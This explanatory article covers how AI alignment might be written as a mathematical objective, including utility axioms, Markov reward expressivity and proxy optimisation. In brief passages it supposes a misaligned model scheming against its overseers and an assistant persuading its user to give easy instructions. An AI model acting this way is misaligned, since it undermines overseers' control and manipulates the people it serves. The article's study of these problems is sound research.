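# Writing AI alignment as a mathematical objective: what a precise statement would have to specify

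## What does it mean to write alignment as a mathematical objective?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to act in accordance with human intentions or values. Some researchers try to state that goal as a mathematical function that scores what the system does or brings about, chosen so that a system that maximises the score serves people well. The practical reason is that a learning algorithm needs its objective as an explicit mathematical function, though people find it hard to express their high-level goals in that form (*Take Goodhart Seriously*, 2025). For example, nobody knows how to write "drive safely and comfortably" in full as a function for a self-driving car (*Alignment via Generalization*, 2026). Engineers optimise a stand-in, or proxy, instead, and the paper defines the alignment problem as the gap between that proxy and the true objective,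 which is what people actually want.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), written before AI alignment was a field, Norbert Wiener considered machines that act too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to step in. He warned that people who use such a machine must first make certain that the purpose they give it is the one they really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". One of his examples was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that, is an older example of the same problem.

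The computer scientist Stuart Russell concludes from such cases that engineers should stop giving machines a fixed written objective. He proposes a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are and treats human behaviour as evidence of them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, formalises the idea as a game between a person who knows the reward function and a system that does not.

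### States, policies and returns

Call the person H and the system that serves her R. Suppose R is a vacuum robot with two time steps left before guests arrive. The floor is in one of two states, dirty or clean, and R has two actions, vacuum and wait. Vacuuming a dirty floor leaves it clean with probability 0.8. A clean floor stays clean, and waiting changes nothing. Each step that ends with a clean floor adds 5 to the reward, and each step spent vacuuming subtracts 2 because of the noise.

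States, actions, transition probabilities and a reward for each step make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of acting over time. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, however the world got there. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation; "vacuum if the floor is dirty, otherwise wait" is one. A trajectory is one complete sequence of states and actions, and its return is the sum of its rewards. From a dirty floor, that policy can produce three trajectories:

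| What happens to the floor | Probability | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean after the first step | 0.8 | (5 − 2) + 5 = 8 |
| Clean only after the second step | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | −2 + (5 − 2) = 1 |
| Still dirty at the end | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | −2 − 2 = −4 |

The expected return is 0.8 × 8 + 0.16 × 1 + 0.04 × (−4) = 6.4. A robot that always waits gets 0, and no policy beats 6.4. Most models also discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor just below 1 for each step of delay. A factor of 0.9 reduces the expected return to 5.96.

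Now suppose H is asleep in the next room, and the penalty for noise rises from 2 to 9. The floor and the motor are the same as before, but "vacuum if dirty" now has an expected return of −2, and the best policy is to wait. The right behaviour depends on the size of this penalty, which can't be worked out from knowledge about floors because it is a fact about H. The choice of what to reward matters just as much. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recall a textbook case in which a robot rewarded for the act of cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again.

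### The template and its blanks

A reward function scores single steps. A utility function, U, scores whole outcomes, in such a way that the better gamble has the higher expected number. With it, the general template is one line:

π* = arg max over π of E[ U(τ) | π ]

The objective is to choose the policy π whose resulting trajectory τ has the highest expected value of U. The sum of rewards in the vacuum example is one possible U.

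The template "R is aligned if it maximises U" rules out nothing on its own, because any behaviour is optimal for some choice of U. For example, if U is 1 for trajectories in which a robot sits in a corner and beeps, and 0 for all others, then sitting and beeping is optimal. The template has content only once somebody has settled what U is and where it comes from. A precise statement has to specify at least seven things.

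| Blank | What it leaves open in H's flat |
|---|---|
| What U ranges over | The floor at the end, the whole evening, or also how R went about it (did it read H's diary to learn when she sleeps?) |
| Whether one number suffices | Whether enough clean floor can make up for waking H, or no amount can |
| Whose values | H's, her flatmate's, the downstairs neighbour's, the manufacturer's |
| On what evidence | What H says, what she does, or what she once typed into the settings |
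| Combined how | If H wants quiet and her flatmate wants a clean floor: a sum, a vote or a veto |
| At what time | What H wants at midnight, next morning, or after a year of living with the robot |
| Optimised how hard | A search for the best of all possible policies, or one that stops at good enough |

Formal papers often fill several of these in their first lines of notation. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) posits a function f, which gives the value humans assign to each state of the world as a number in some interval, and a function g, which the trained agent ends up with. This is a reasonable way to start a proof, but it assumes that value depends on the state of the world and not on how the world reached it, that a single number can express that value, and that humans collectively have one such function.

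In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the most common way of filling the blanks. They identify four assumptions in it: that people behave roughly as if maximising a utility function, that rational agency consists in maximising expected utility, that aligning a system with one person means satisfying that person's preferences, and that aligning it with many people means satisfying their aggregate preferences. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the next, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against all four. They propose that an AI assistant should instead answer to standards for what a good assistant does, negotiated among the people with a stake in it. On their view, no individual's preferences can fill the "whose values" blank.

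### Six things a system could serve

Even if we consider only H, "values" can mean several things. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible targets. An invented case shows how they can differ. H, who has hardly slept for two nights, tells her household assistant, "Keep the flat quiet until I finish this report." On other evenings, she has answered every call from a friend within seconds. Her deadline has just been moved back a week, but she hasn't read the email about it. In the next room, her flatmate is giving a violin lesson at a time they agreed on long ago.

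| Target | R does what… | In H's flat, R… |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | H tells it to do | silences everything, the smoke alarm included |
| Expressed intentions | H means it to do | mutes the phones and asks the flatmate to stop the lesson, but leaves the smoke alarm on |
| Revealed preferences | H's behaviour shows she prefers | puts her friends' calls through |
| Informed preferences | H would want if she were rational and informed | interrupts her with the email |
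| Interests | is objectively best for H | urges her to stop work and go to bed |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as a person or society defines it | lets the violin lesson go on |

Each row calls for a different U, and Gabriel finds problems with all of them. Following instructions literally can give H what she asked for instead of what she wanted, as happened to Midas. Intentions can be misinformed or malicious, and a fast system cannot wait for H to form one about each situation. Data on revealed preferences exist, but people choose things that harm them, and some want to control or hurt others. People who have always had little may also have learned to want little. The data also include very few emergencies, where R's conduct could matter most. Preferences can be malicious even when they are well informed. Interests are also a flawed basis for U, because theft might be in H's interest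 even though she is not entitled to steal.

Gabriel favours aligning AI with values, expressed as principles. He grants that engineers could only align a system with somebody's beliefs about value, and that this leaves open which principles to use and who may choose them.

The targets differ in what could determine U. H's words, circumstances and choices are direct evidence of her instructions, intentions and revealed preferences. To determine her informed preferences, R would need a model of a hypothetical, better-informed H. If the target is her interests or what R morally ought to do, specifying U requires a theory of the good or the right, which no record of her behaviour contains.

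Gabriel also doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", the idea that engineers can solve the technical problem first and then add whatever values they like. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise reward, has much the same structure as act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. A theory of rights, which rules out doing certain things to a person however much happiness they would produce, fits less easily into a system that maximises reward. If he is right, choosing reinforcement learning already makes some values easier to specify than others.

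### One word, several formalisations

Gabriel's list concerns what R should be aligned to. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, also ask what researchers are trying to align, and find three answers in the machine-learning literature.

Under Task Reliability, a system is aligned if it does what its developers or users want, and researchers study its measurable behaviour on tasks. Under Social Judiciousness, a system is misaligned if its outputs create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable trends in society, so researchers also study the setting in which people deploy it. Under Takeover Avoidance, a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. Researchers who hold this ideal care mainly about the targets that future, far more capable systems will pursue.

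These ideals can conflict. A recommender system that maximises clicks, as its designers wished, achieves Task Reliability but fails at Social Judiciousness if it leaves its users addicted or polarised. Training a language model to make fewer false statements helps against misinformation, but researchers worried about takeover may object that it also makes the model more competent. A misaligned model that better understands its situation could scheme more effectively against its overseers. Jha and colleagues support these claims with arguments and cases, and leave it to experiment to establish how often such training increases a model's capacity to scheme.

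The template's U plays a different role in each of the three ideals. In Task Reliability it scores outputs, and in Social Judiciousness it scores the state of society. Takeover Avoidance sets a condition on whatever U a powerful system turns out to have, without specifying a particular U to maximise. Two teams can therefore both report progress on "alignment" while having formalised different things.

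LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is sacrificed to achieve it, rather than treating alignment as a yes-or-no property. He also describes a kind of failure that the template does not cover. Even if someone specifies the objective perfectly, things may still go wrong because the people in charge cannot monitor or verify what the system does.

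### Measuring alignment instead of maximising it

"Aligned enough" calls for a scale. An objective picks out a policy, whereas a measure takes a policy or rule that somebody already has and gives it a score. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, define one for norms, by which they mean rules that govern behaviour. They model the world as states with actions leading from one to another. A value, for a particular person, is a function Prf(s, s′) between −1 and 1 that states how much she prefers state s′ to state s in the light of that value. A norm changes where actions lead. Under a 20 per cent income tax, for instance, payday moves a person with x in the bank to x + 0.8 × salary instead of x + salary. The degree of alignment of norm n with value v is then an average:

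Algn(n, v) = (sum of Prf over every step of every path under n) ÷ (total number of steps)

A positive score means that the world tends to move towards states the person prefers.

Their worked example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the value is equality. Each player gets 6 points if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose both have 6 points, and then the first cooperates while the second defects. Without taxes, the totals become 6 and 15. Under a progressive tax that takes 5 from a gain of 9, they become 6 and 10. If inequality is the gap between the totals divided by the larger total, it rises from 0 to 0.6 in the untaxed game and to 0.4 in the taxed one. The step scores −0.6 without the tax and −0.4 with it, so the taxed game looks better aligned with equality.

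That verdict depends on what the first player takes "equality" to mean. Sierra and colleagues try four readings, the last of which counts only the player's own gain. They sampled 20,000 games of ten rounds for each combination of reading and style of play. When the first player always cooperates and the second plays at random, the progressive tax scores best on the strict reading and worst on the self-interested one. When both play at random, no norm scores best on any reading. Like the template, the measure is incomplete until its terms are specified, beginning with whose preferences count.

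*Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) restates the measure for Markov decision processes and applies it to a car. On the value of safety, the norm "always drive slow" scores 0 and "drive fast when safe" scores about −0.22. The slow car scores only 0 because the measure averages changes in safety, and the car stays safe throughout. A car that was wrecked from the first step to the last would also score 0. Both papers weight all paths equally, an acknowledged simplification, so a rare crash counts as heavily as a common one.

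Even so, the definition is more explicit than most. Researchers who study norms often use a function for how far each norm promotes each value. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* notes that they typically overlook the mathematics of this function, though the proposal by Sierra and colleagues is an exception.

A measure becomes an objective when someone searches for whatever scores highest on it. Sierra and colleagues propose such searches at the end of their paper. One is for the set of norms with the best alignment score for a group, which is the template with norms in place of policies. Another is for the "optimal" way of aggregating the group's preferences, meaning the one that gives the highest alignment score. Taken literally, this second search would let a government improve its score without changing any norms, by choosing the aggregation rule that scores its existing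 norms highest.

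## Can human values be expressed as one number to maximise?

The template π* = arg max E[U(τ) | π] scores every outcome with a single number. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out what somebody's preferences must be like for such a number to exist. Their theorem concerns lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. Write p ≿ q if H likes lottery p at least as much as lottery q, and p ~ q if she is indifferent between them. The mixture αp + (1 − α)r gives her p with probability α and r otherwise. There are four axioms:

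| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | H can rank any two lotteries, or is indifferent between them | p ≿ q or q ≿ p |
| Transitivity | Her rankings never run in a circle | If p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged | p ≿ q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≿ αq + (1 − α)r, for 0 < α < 1 |
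| Continuity | If q ranks between p and r, some gamble on p and r is exactly as good as q | If p ≿ q ≿ r, then αp + (1 − α)r ~ q for some α from 0 to 1 |

H's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that she likes p at least as much as q exactly when p's expected u is at least as high as q's. This function is unique except for its scale and zero point, so replacing u with au + b, where a > 0, leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged.

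The numbers come from choices between gambles. In H's flat, the best outcome, a clean floor and unbroken sleep, gets a utility of 1, and the worst, a dirty floor and a broken night, gets 0. To score a dirty floor with unbroken sleep, we find the gamble between the best and worst outcomes that H considers exactly as good. If that gamble has a 0.8 chance of the best outcome, the utility is 0.8. Continuity ensures that such a gamble exists, and independence ensures that the resulting numbers rank all other gambles correctly. The 0.8 is not an amount of happiness, and the theorem gives no basis for comparing it with her flatmate's 0.8.

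Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote out the proof of u's existence and uniqueness in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every inference. The proof does not establish whether people's preferences satisfy the axioms. Li calls completeness an idealisation and notes that the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices between gambles, counts against independence.

### A value against each axiom

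**Completeness.** Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, adding 100 euros to one option would make her prefer it. If she still prefers neither, she has what they call a preferential gap. They also cite empirical studies in which people have such gaps.

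**Transitivity.** Suppose H gives quiet, light and low rent equal weight when she compares two flats, and prefers the one that is better on at least two of the three. From best to worst, the flats rank A, B, C for quiet, B, C, A for light, and C, A, B for rent. She therefore prefers A to B on quiet and rent, B to C on quiet and light, and C to A on light and rent. Her rule is reasonable, but it makes her preferences circular.

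Circular preferences also appear when developers pool many people's judgements to train a language model. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) works through a case with three responses in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two thirds of comparisons. Any reward function gives each response a number, and the differences between those numbers sum to zero around the circle. But each win rate of two thirds requires a positive difference (ln 2, or about 0.69, in the usual model), and three positive differences cannot sum to zero, so no reward function can match all three win rates, even with more data.

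**Independence.** A mother has one concert ticket and two children, Ann and Ben. She is indifferent between Ann getting it (A) and Ben getting it (B), but she would rather toss a coin than simply hand it to either. Independence requires that if A ~ B, then mixing each half and half with B gives ½A + ½B ~ ½B + ½B, which is B. The coin toss is therefore no better than giving Ben the ticket, which contradicts her preference. A defender of the axiom can reply that "Ben gets the ticket after a fair draw" and "Ben gets it because his mother picked him" are different outcomes. This removes the contradiction, but U must then cover how things come about as well as what happens. If outcomes can be redescribed this way without limit, almost any pattern of choice can be made to satisfy the axioms.

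**Continuity.** H might refuse to accept any risk of her child's death, however small, in exchange for a clean floor. She then prefers a dirty floor to every gamble between "clean floor" and "child dies" in which death has a nonzero probability. This violates continuity, which requires some probability at which she is indifferent between the gamble and the dirty floor. Many parents would say they hold this value, but their behaviour fits continuity better, since most of them drive their children to the cinema and so accept a small risk of death for a modest pleasure.

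Defenders of the axioms also argue that a person who violates them can be exploited. Someone with circular preferences will pay a small fee for each swap from C to B to A and back to C, and end up with the same thing but less money. The parallel argument for completeness is weaker. Suppose H cannot rank job B against job A, or against A+, which is job A with a slightly higher salary. If she swaps A+ for B and then B for A, she ends up with a lower salary than she could have kept. But she can avoid this by never accepting something worse than an option she has already turned down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that Petersen (2023) proved that a rule of this kind protects agents with incomplete preferences from such traps. They conclude that rationality does not require completeness. The rule does require H to remember what she turned down, so her choices depend on her past as well as on her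 current options.

### From outcomes to rewards

In reinforcement learning, the system receives its score step by step, so a number for each outcome is not enough. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to find exactly when this is true.

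The argument starts from preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions. If those preferences satisfy the four axioms, every history h has a utility u(h). If the reward for each step is defined as the amount by which it raises u, the rewards add up to u, and the hypothesis follows. But a reward defined this way may depend on everything that has happened so far, so a system with limited memory may be unable to compute it. The rewards engineers use in practice are Markov, meaning they depend only on the latest step.

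To get Markov rewards, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. In terms of utility, the axiom is:

u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)], with γ(t) between 0 and 1

Adding the same first step to two futures may shrink the difference between them, but it may not widen or reverse it. The published axiom expresses this condition using only preferences between lotteries. For instance, when γ is 1 and H faces a coin toss between two evenings, H doesn't care which of them would start with an hour's wait. The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when each step t has a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) such that u(t then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). This proof also exists in Lean.

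Keeping a promise violates the new axiom. Suppose H would rather stay at home on an ordinary Saturday than visit her aunt, but in step t she promises to visit. After t, visiting is better than staying at home. The difference between the two futures has changed sign, which cannot result from multiplying it by a γ between 0 and 1.

It also matters whose preferences these are. Bowling and colleagues call a goal subjective when the agent that maximises the reward also holds the preferences and can compute the reward from what it observes. They call a goal objective when a designer holds the preferences, makes her own observations, and sends rewards to the agent. Alignment involves an objective goal, with H as the designer and R as the agent. The theorem still holds, but the axioms now apply to H's experience. If her calendar shows the promise every time she looks at it, the reward she sends can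 depend on her latest observation alone. R cannot see the calendar, so to R the same rewards seem to depend on the past.

Psychologists have documented many ways human choices depart from the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that stating a goal is different from pursuing it, and that a person can pursue a coherent goal badly. This defends the hypothesis as a claim about goals, but it doesn't help a system that has to infer those goals from people's choices.

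### Treating two neighbours alike

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found tasks that no Markov reward can express, and two states are enough to show why. Suppose R delivers parcels to two neighbours in turn, Mr Abe and Ms Bell. At each door it can either carry the parcel upstairs or leave it in the hall. H doesn't mind which, as long as R treats both neighbours alike. The state records only whose door R is at. Let the rewards for carrying be a₁ and b₁, and the rewards for leaving the parcel in the hall a₀ and b₀. Ignoring discounting, each round of two deliveries scores:

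| Policy | Alike? | Score per round |
|---|---|---|
| Carry for both | Yes | a₁ + b₁ |
| Leave for both | Yes | a₀ + b₀ |
| Carry for Abe, leave for Bell | No | a₁ + b₀ |
| Leave for Abe, carry for Bell | No | a₀ + b₁ |

The two fair policies together score a₁ + b₁ + a₀ + b₀, and so do the two unfair ones. If both fair policies are optimal, both unfair ones must be optimal too, since otherwise one of them would score above the optimum. Letting one fair policy score higher than the other doesn't help, because the equal totals still prevent both fair policies from beating both unfair ones. The argument also holds with discounting, which only changes the weights. The problem arises because a Markov reward for what R does at Bell's door can't depend on what R did at Abe's, while fairness here depends entirely on the relation between the two.

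Abel and colleagues use the opposite of this case, in which the acceptable policies take a different action in each state. In another of their examples, a robot on a grid may pick any direction but should always move in that direction, and the state records only its position. They consider tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories. For each definition, they prove that there are tasks in some environments that no Markov reward can express. The proof assumes a finite environment and deterministic policies and rewards.

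They also give algorithms that, for a given task and environment, quickly find a suitable reward function or establish that none exists. They ran one of these on random tasks in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and found that some tasks were inexpressible under nearly every setting they tried. The more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the fewer tasks a reward could express. Random tasks are a poor guide to how often human values would be inexpressible, but the result shows that the failures are not confined to a few contrived puzzles. They also prove that a task can be expressible in each of two environments separately even when no single reward function expresses it in both, which matters for anyone who writes a reward before knowing where R will work.

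### Repairs and what they cost

The most direct repair is to have the state also record what R did at the last door. A reward of 1 for doing the same again then solves the delivery problem. But recording one yes-or-no action doubles the number of states, and recording the last twenty multiplies it by more than a million. Engineers can keep the memory small with a reward machine, a short list of stages that tracks how far a task has progressed, but then somebody has to decide which parts of the past matter.

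Scoring whole histories without any such restriction brings back the problem of the beeping robot, because every behaviour fits some utility function. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may like apples more, or she may value exactly that sequence of purchases and nothing else. Only the first explanation helps predict what she will buy next week.

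*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the rewards the same and changes how they are combined. If H's sleep scores 6, 6 and 6 over three nights under one policy and 9, 9 and 1 under another, the second policy has the higher sum (19 against 18), but the first has the higher minimum. The paper shows that standard learning algorithms can optimise the minimum, the maximum, the mean and several other summaries by keeping a few running figures, such as the number of steps and the total so far. Choosing among these summaries still requires knowing about H, such as whether her worst night matters more than her average night.

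If some values seem to take absolute priority, one can drop the continuity axiom. In the 1950s Melvin Hausner proved that preferences satisfying the other three axioms can still be represented by expected utility, except that each utility is a list of numbers. The first entries are compared first, and later entries are used in order to break ties. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study a simple case in which one outcome is so bad that any lottery that could produce it is worse than any that could not. Two numbers are then enough. R first maximises the probability of avoiding the disaster, then uses ordinary expected utility to choose among policies that tie. They prove that, with suitable discounting, a single deterministic policy is still best from every starting state, as it is with ordinary rewards.

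When one goal has strict priority over the others, even a tiny risk to it outweighs any gain on the rest. A vacuum robot whose first priority is "no fires" will never clean if running the motor carries a one-in-a-billion risk of an electrical fire and standing still carries none. Shakerinava and colleagues say that such objectives suit only cases in which the goals cannot be traded off, and that these cases may be uncommon in practice. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes one such case, an instruction to shut down, which would take priority over whatever task the system is doing.

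A softer option is to give R several rewards and set a minimum or maximum for some of them. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that biological drives such as hunger work this way. Because the body has lethal limits, a drive is something to satisfy rather than maximise, as in "gather food while keeping risk within a survival budget". Rewards with limits can also express more than a single reward can. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that for any set of deterministic policies, some set of several Markov rewards can pick it out. For the two neighbours, one reward could be +1 for carrying Abe's parcel and −1 for carrying Bell's, and another could be the reverse. If neither total may fall below zero, both must equal zero, so only the fair policies qualify.

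But limits on averages violate independence, as Bowling and colleagues point out. Suppose H allows R at most a 10 per cent chance of waking her, and otherwise wants as much cleaning as possible:

| Plan | Chance of waking H | Cleaning done |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 20% | 10 |
| Light | 10% | 5 |
| Wait | 0% | 0 |

The light clean ranks above the thorough clean because the thorough clean exceeds H's limit on the chance of being woken. The ranking reverses if R tosses a coin to choose between cleaning and waiting. Tossing between the thorough clean and waiting gives a 10 per cent chance of waking H and an average of 5 units of cleaning, while tossing between the light clean and waiting gives a 5 per cent chance and 2.5 units. Both are within the limit, so the option with more cleaning ranks higher. The coin toss therefore lets R sometimes do the thorough clean that H's limit was meant to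 prevent. In problems of this kind, the best policy may have to randomise, and it may depend on where R starts.

Finally, one can give up completeness and let R represent H's preferences with gaps, for instance by giving each option a range of utilities instead of a single figure. This describes the person choosing whether to emigrate more accurately. It also avoids a mistake in learning from comparisons. Benavoli and colleagues prove that people who have to choose between options they cannot compare will look irrational to the system, because they may choose one way today and the other way tomorrow. But R still has to pick one policy when it acts. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) raises this objection to every method that keeps several objectives separate. R can apply hidden weights, which brings back the single number; choose arbitrarily, which gives up the claim to be acting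 on anyone's values; or ask a human, which becomes impractical if R must do it for every decision. Asking is still reasonable when the gaps are rare, and researchers cite incomplete preferences as one reason systems should defer to people.

By September 2026, the debate had moved from whether reward is enough to which notation suits which goal. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to sentences. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the ranking of policies it produces in combination with the other rewards and the rule for adding them up. The paper lists eleven ways of writing down goals and compares what each can express with how easy it is to compute with. Plain Markov reward works well with dynamic programming, the standard method of solving a problem step by step from its end, but it expresses less than most of the others. Reward functions written as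 small programs can express goals that unfold over time, as can temporal logic, which can state conditions such as "always" and "until". For satisficing, in which the agent looks for something good enough, the paper lists the ease of computation as "unknown". It leaves open which axioms goals ought to satisfy, and whether a theory should begin with rewards or with preferences.

### Do people have a utility function at all?

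All these repairs start from preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people work out their preferences from values such as honesty, beauty or helpfulness. These values carry much more content than a preference, which only ranks one option above another. Suppose H and her flatmate have both chosen quiet evenings every day for a year, H because she likes to concentrate and her flatmate because the neighbours have a baby. One utility function fits both records, but it will be wrong about one of them when the neighbours move out, because only the flatmate's reason for keeping quiet will be gone.

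Judging whether an act was helpful takes more than reading off a measurement, because one has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act brought it closer. This complicates the idea of making concentration and consideration separate features in the utility function, each with its own weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in three stages: evaluate the options by each value separately, weigh the results against each other where the person is willing to, and then decide. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) makes the same criticism of current language models, whose developers train them on preferences instead of values and treat those preferences as universal and unchanging.

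Spizzirri goes further, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure. If Berlin is right, there are no correct weights to discover, and the true utility function that some alignment methods try to estimate does not exist. Making R uncertain about H's utility function would not solve this, because R would still assume that she has one.

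This argument depends on Berlin's thesis, which Spizzirri mostly adopts rather than defends. People whose values have no common measure still have to act, and they do so every day without finding the correct weights. The argument therefore implies that R should be careful about treating H's choice as evidence of a ranking, or about making the choice for her, but not that no number can be useful. Spizzirri's conclusion is narrower than that. A fixed specification is often adequate for a bounded tool that people monitor, but becomes dangerous as systems act more autonomously and change the world the specification was written for.

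Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise accept that utility functions are useful because they are compact, and that people are usually willing to trade their values off within a single task. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) measured such trade-offs in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. They asked people to compare the overall results of heart allocation systems, such as deaths on the waiting list, survival after transplant and equity. From about 40 answers per person, they learned each person's weights for these results, then combined everyone's weights into one function. Language models that also had the participants' written explanations predicted their choices no better than the weighted sum did. Zilberstein and colleagues then optimised an allocation policy for the combined function, and it achieved 95 per cent of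 the best score possible with hindsight, compared with 66 per cent for the current US policy.

Those percentages are calculated with the learned function, so they show how well the new policy scores on that function. Only the comparison with language models is evidence of how well the function represents people's values. The weighted sum was also a practical necessity. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if people's utilities could take any form in which more of a good thing is never worse, finding the best compromise could require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. And because participants compared only system-wide results, a view about how doctors should choose between two particular patients could affect the function only through its effect on those results. A single number is not a complete account of human values, but within these limits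 it was still enough to identify a policy that did much better by the trade-offs people had expressed.

A general assistant cannot simply add such numbers together. Suppose R has a separate reward function for each instruction H might give, and maximises their total. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that R then has a reason to influence which instructions it receives, for example by persuading H to ask for things that are easy to do well. They suggest deliberately leaving R's preferences incomplete, so that it ranks the ways of carrying out a given series of instructions but has no preference between one series and another. They say it is still unclear how to build this into a large system.

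## How much harm does a nearly correct objective do?

Even where one number is enough, the person who writes the function for it will get some of it wrong. A small error can cause a large loss, because R looks for the options that score highest on the written objective, and those may be the ones where the error is largest.

Suppose R has 100 minutes of battery a day to divide between cleaning (x) and cooking (y). The value to H is √x + √y, so the first minutes spent on either task are worth more than later ones. The best plan is an even split, worth √50 + √50, or about 14.1. But H's written objective counts only cleaning. If R starts with 10 minutes of cleaning and raises its score step by step, this happens:

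| Cleaning (the proxy) | Cooking | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

Up to the even split, the proxy and the true value rise together, so H has good reason to trust her objective. After that, the true value falls, slowly at first. When R moves the last minute from cooking to cleaning, the true value drops by 0.95, almost two thirds of what H lost over the first forty minutes moved after the even split. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

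The size of an error in the written objective is a poor guide to how much value is lost. If H had counted both tasks but given cleaning double weight, writing 2√x + √y, R would clean for 80 minutes and cook for 20, which is worth 13.4. If she had got the weights right to within one per cent but forgotten diminishing returns, writing x + 0.99y, R would spend the whole battery on cleaning, and the result would again be worth 10.

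### Leaving something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. In their model, H's utility rises with each of L attributes of the world. The cost of a state also rises with each attribute, and R can only reach states whose cost is within a fixed limit. Each attribute has a minimum value. The proxy rises with some of these attributes but leaves out at least one.

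Their first theorem is that if R's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its floor. If one were above its floor, R could lower it a little, use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy counts, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

Their second theorem gives conditions under which the result is bad for H. It assumes that, for any given level of utility, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns on every attribute, plus some technical conditions, guarantee this. Then, if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough, optimising any proxy by any method eventually takes H's utility below that level.

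The loss arises mostly because cooking and cleaning share a battery. If cooking had its own battery, R would gain nothing by cutting cooking, and H would lose only the improvements she forgot to ask for. The floor and the shape of the utility function determine how large the loss can get. With square roots and a floor of zero, H's utility is still at least 10 after R has spent the whole battery on cleaning. If her utility were log x + log y instead, it would fall without limit as cooking approached zero.

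In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that the second theorem's assumption is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee harm when the floor is not low enough. Suppose R starts with 16 minutes of cleaning, 9 of cooking and the rest of the battery unused. H's value is 7, and optimising for cleaning alone raises it to 10. The assumption is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, though a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

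Neth instead proposes the condition that some omitted attribute is above its floor now, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. Together with the first theorem, this condition implies that optimising the proxy eventually leaves H worse off than when she started. A start of 30 minutes' cleaning and 70 minutes' cooking meets it, since that plan is worth 13.8 and no plan without cooking is worth more than 10. H can check the condition by ranking states, without knowing their exact utilities. The result describes where optimisation ends, but not how soon the harm begins.

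One remedy is to change the proxy as R works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility H gains from it per unit of the limited resource, here minutes. With 30 minutes spent on cleaning and 70 on cooking, one more minute is worth about 0.09 if spent on cleaning and 0.06 if spent on cooking, so "more cleaning" is a good objective for now. At the even split the sensitivities are equal, and H should stop R or give it a new objective. They prove that H keeps gaining if she always names the most sensitive attributes, R wastes nothing, and R changes the world slowly compared with how often she reviews it. If R can also hold every omitted attribute fixed, a suitable series of proxies leads to the best feasible state.

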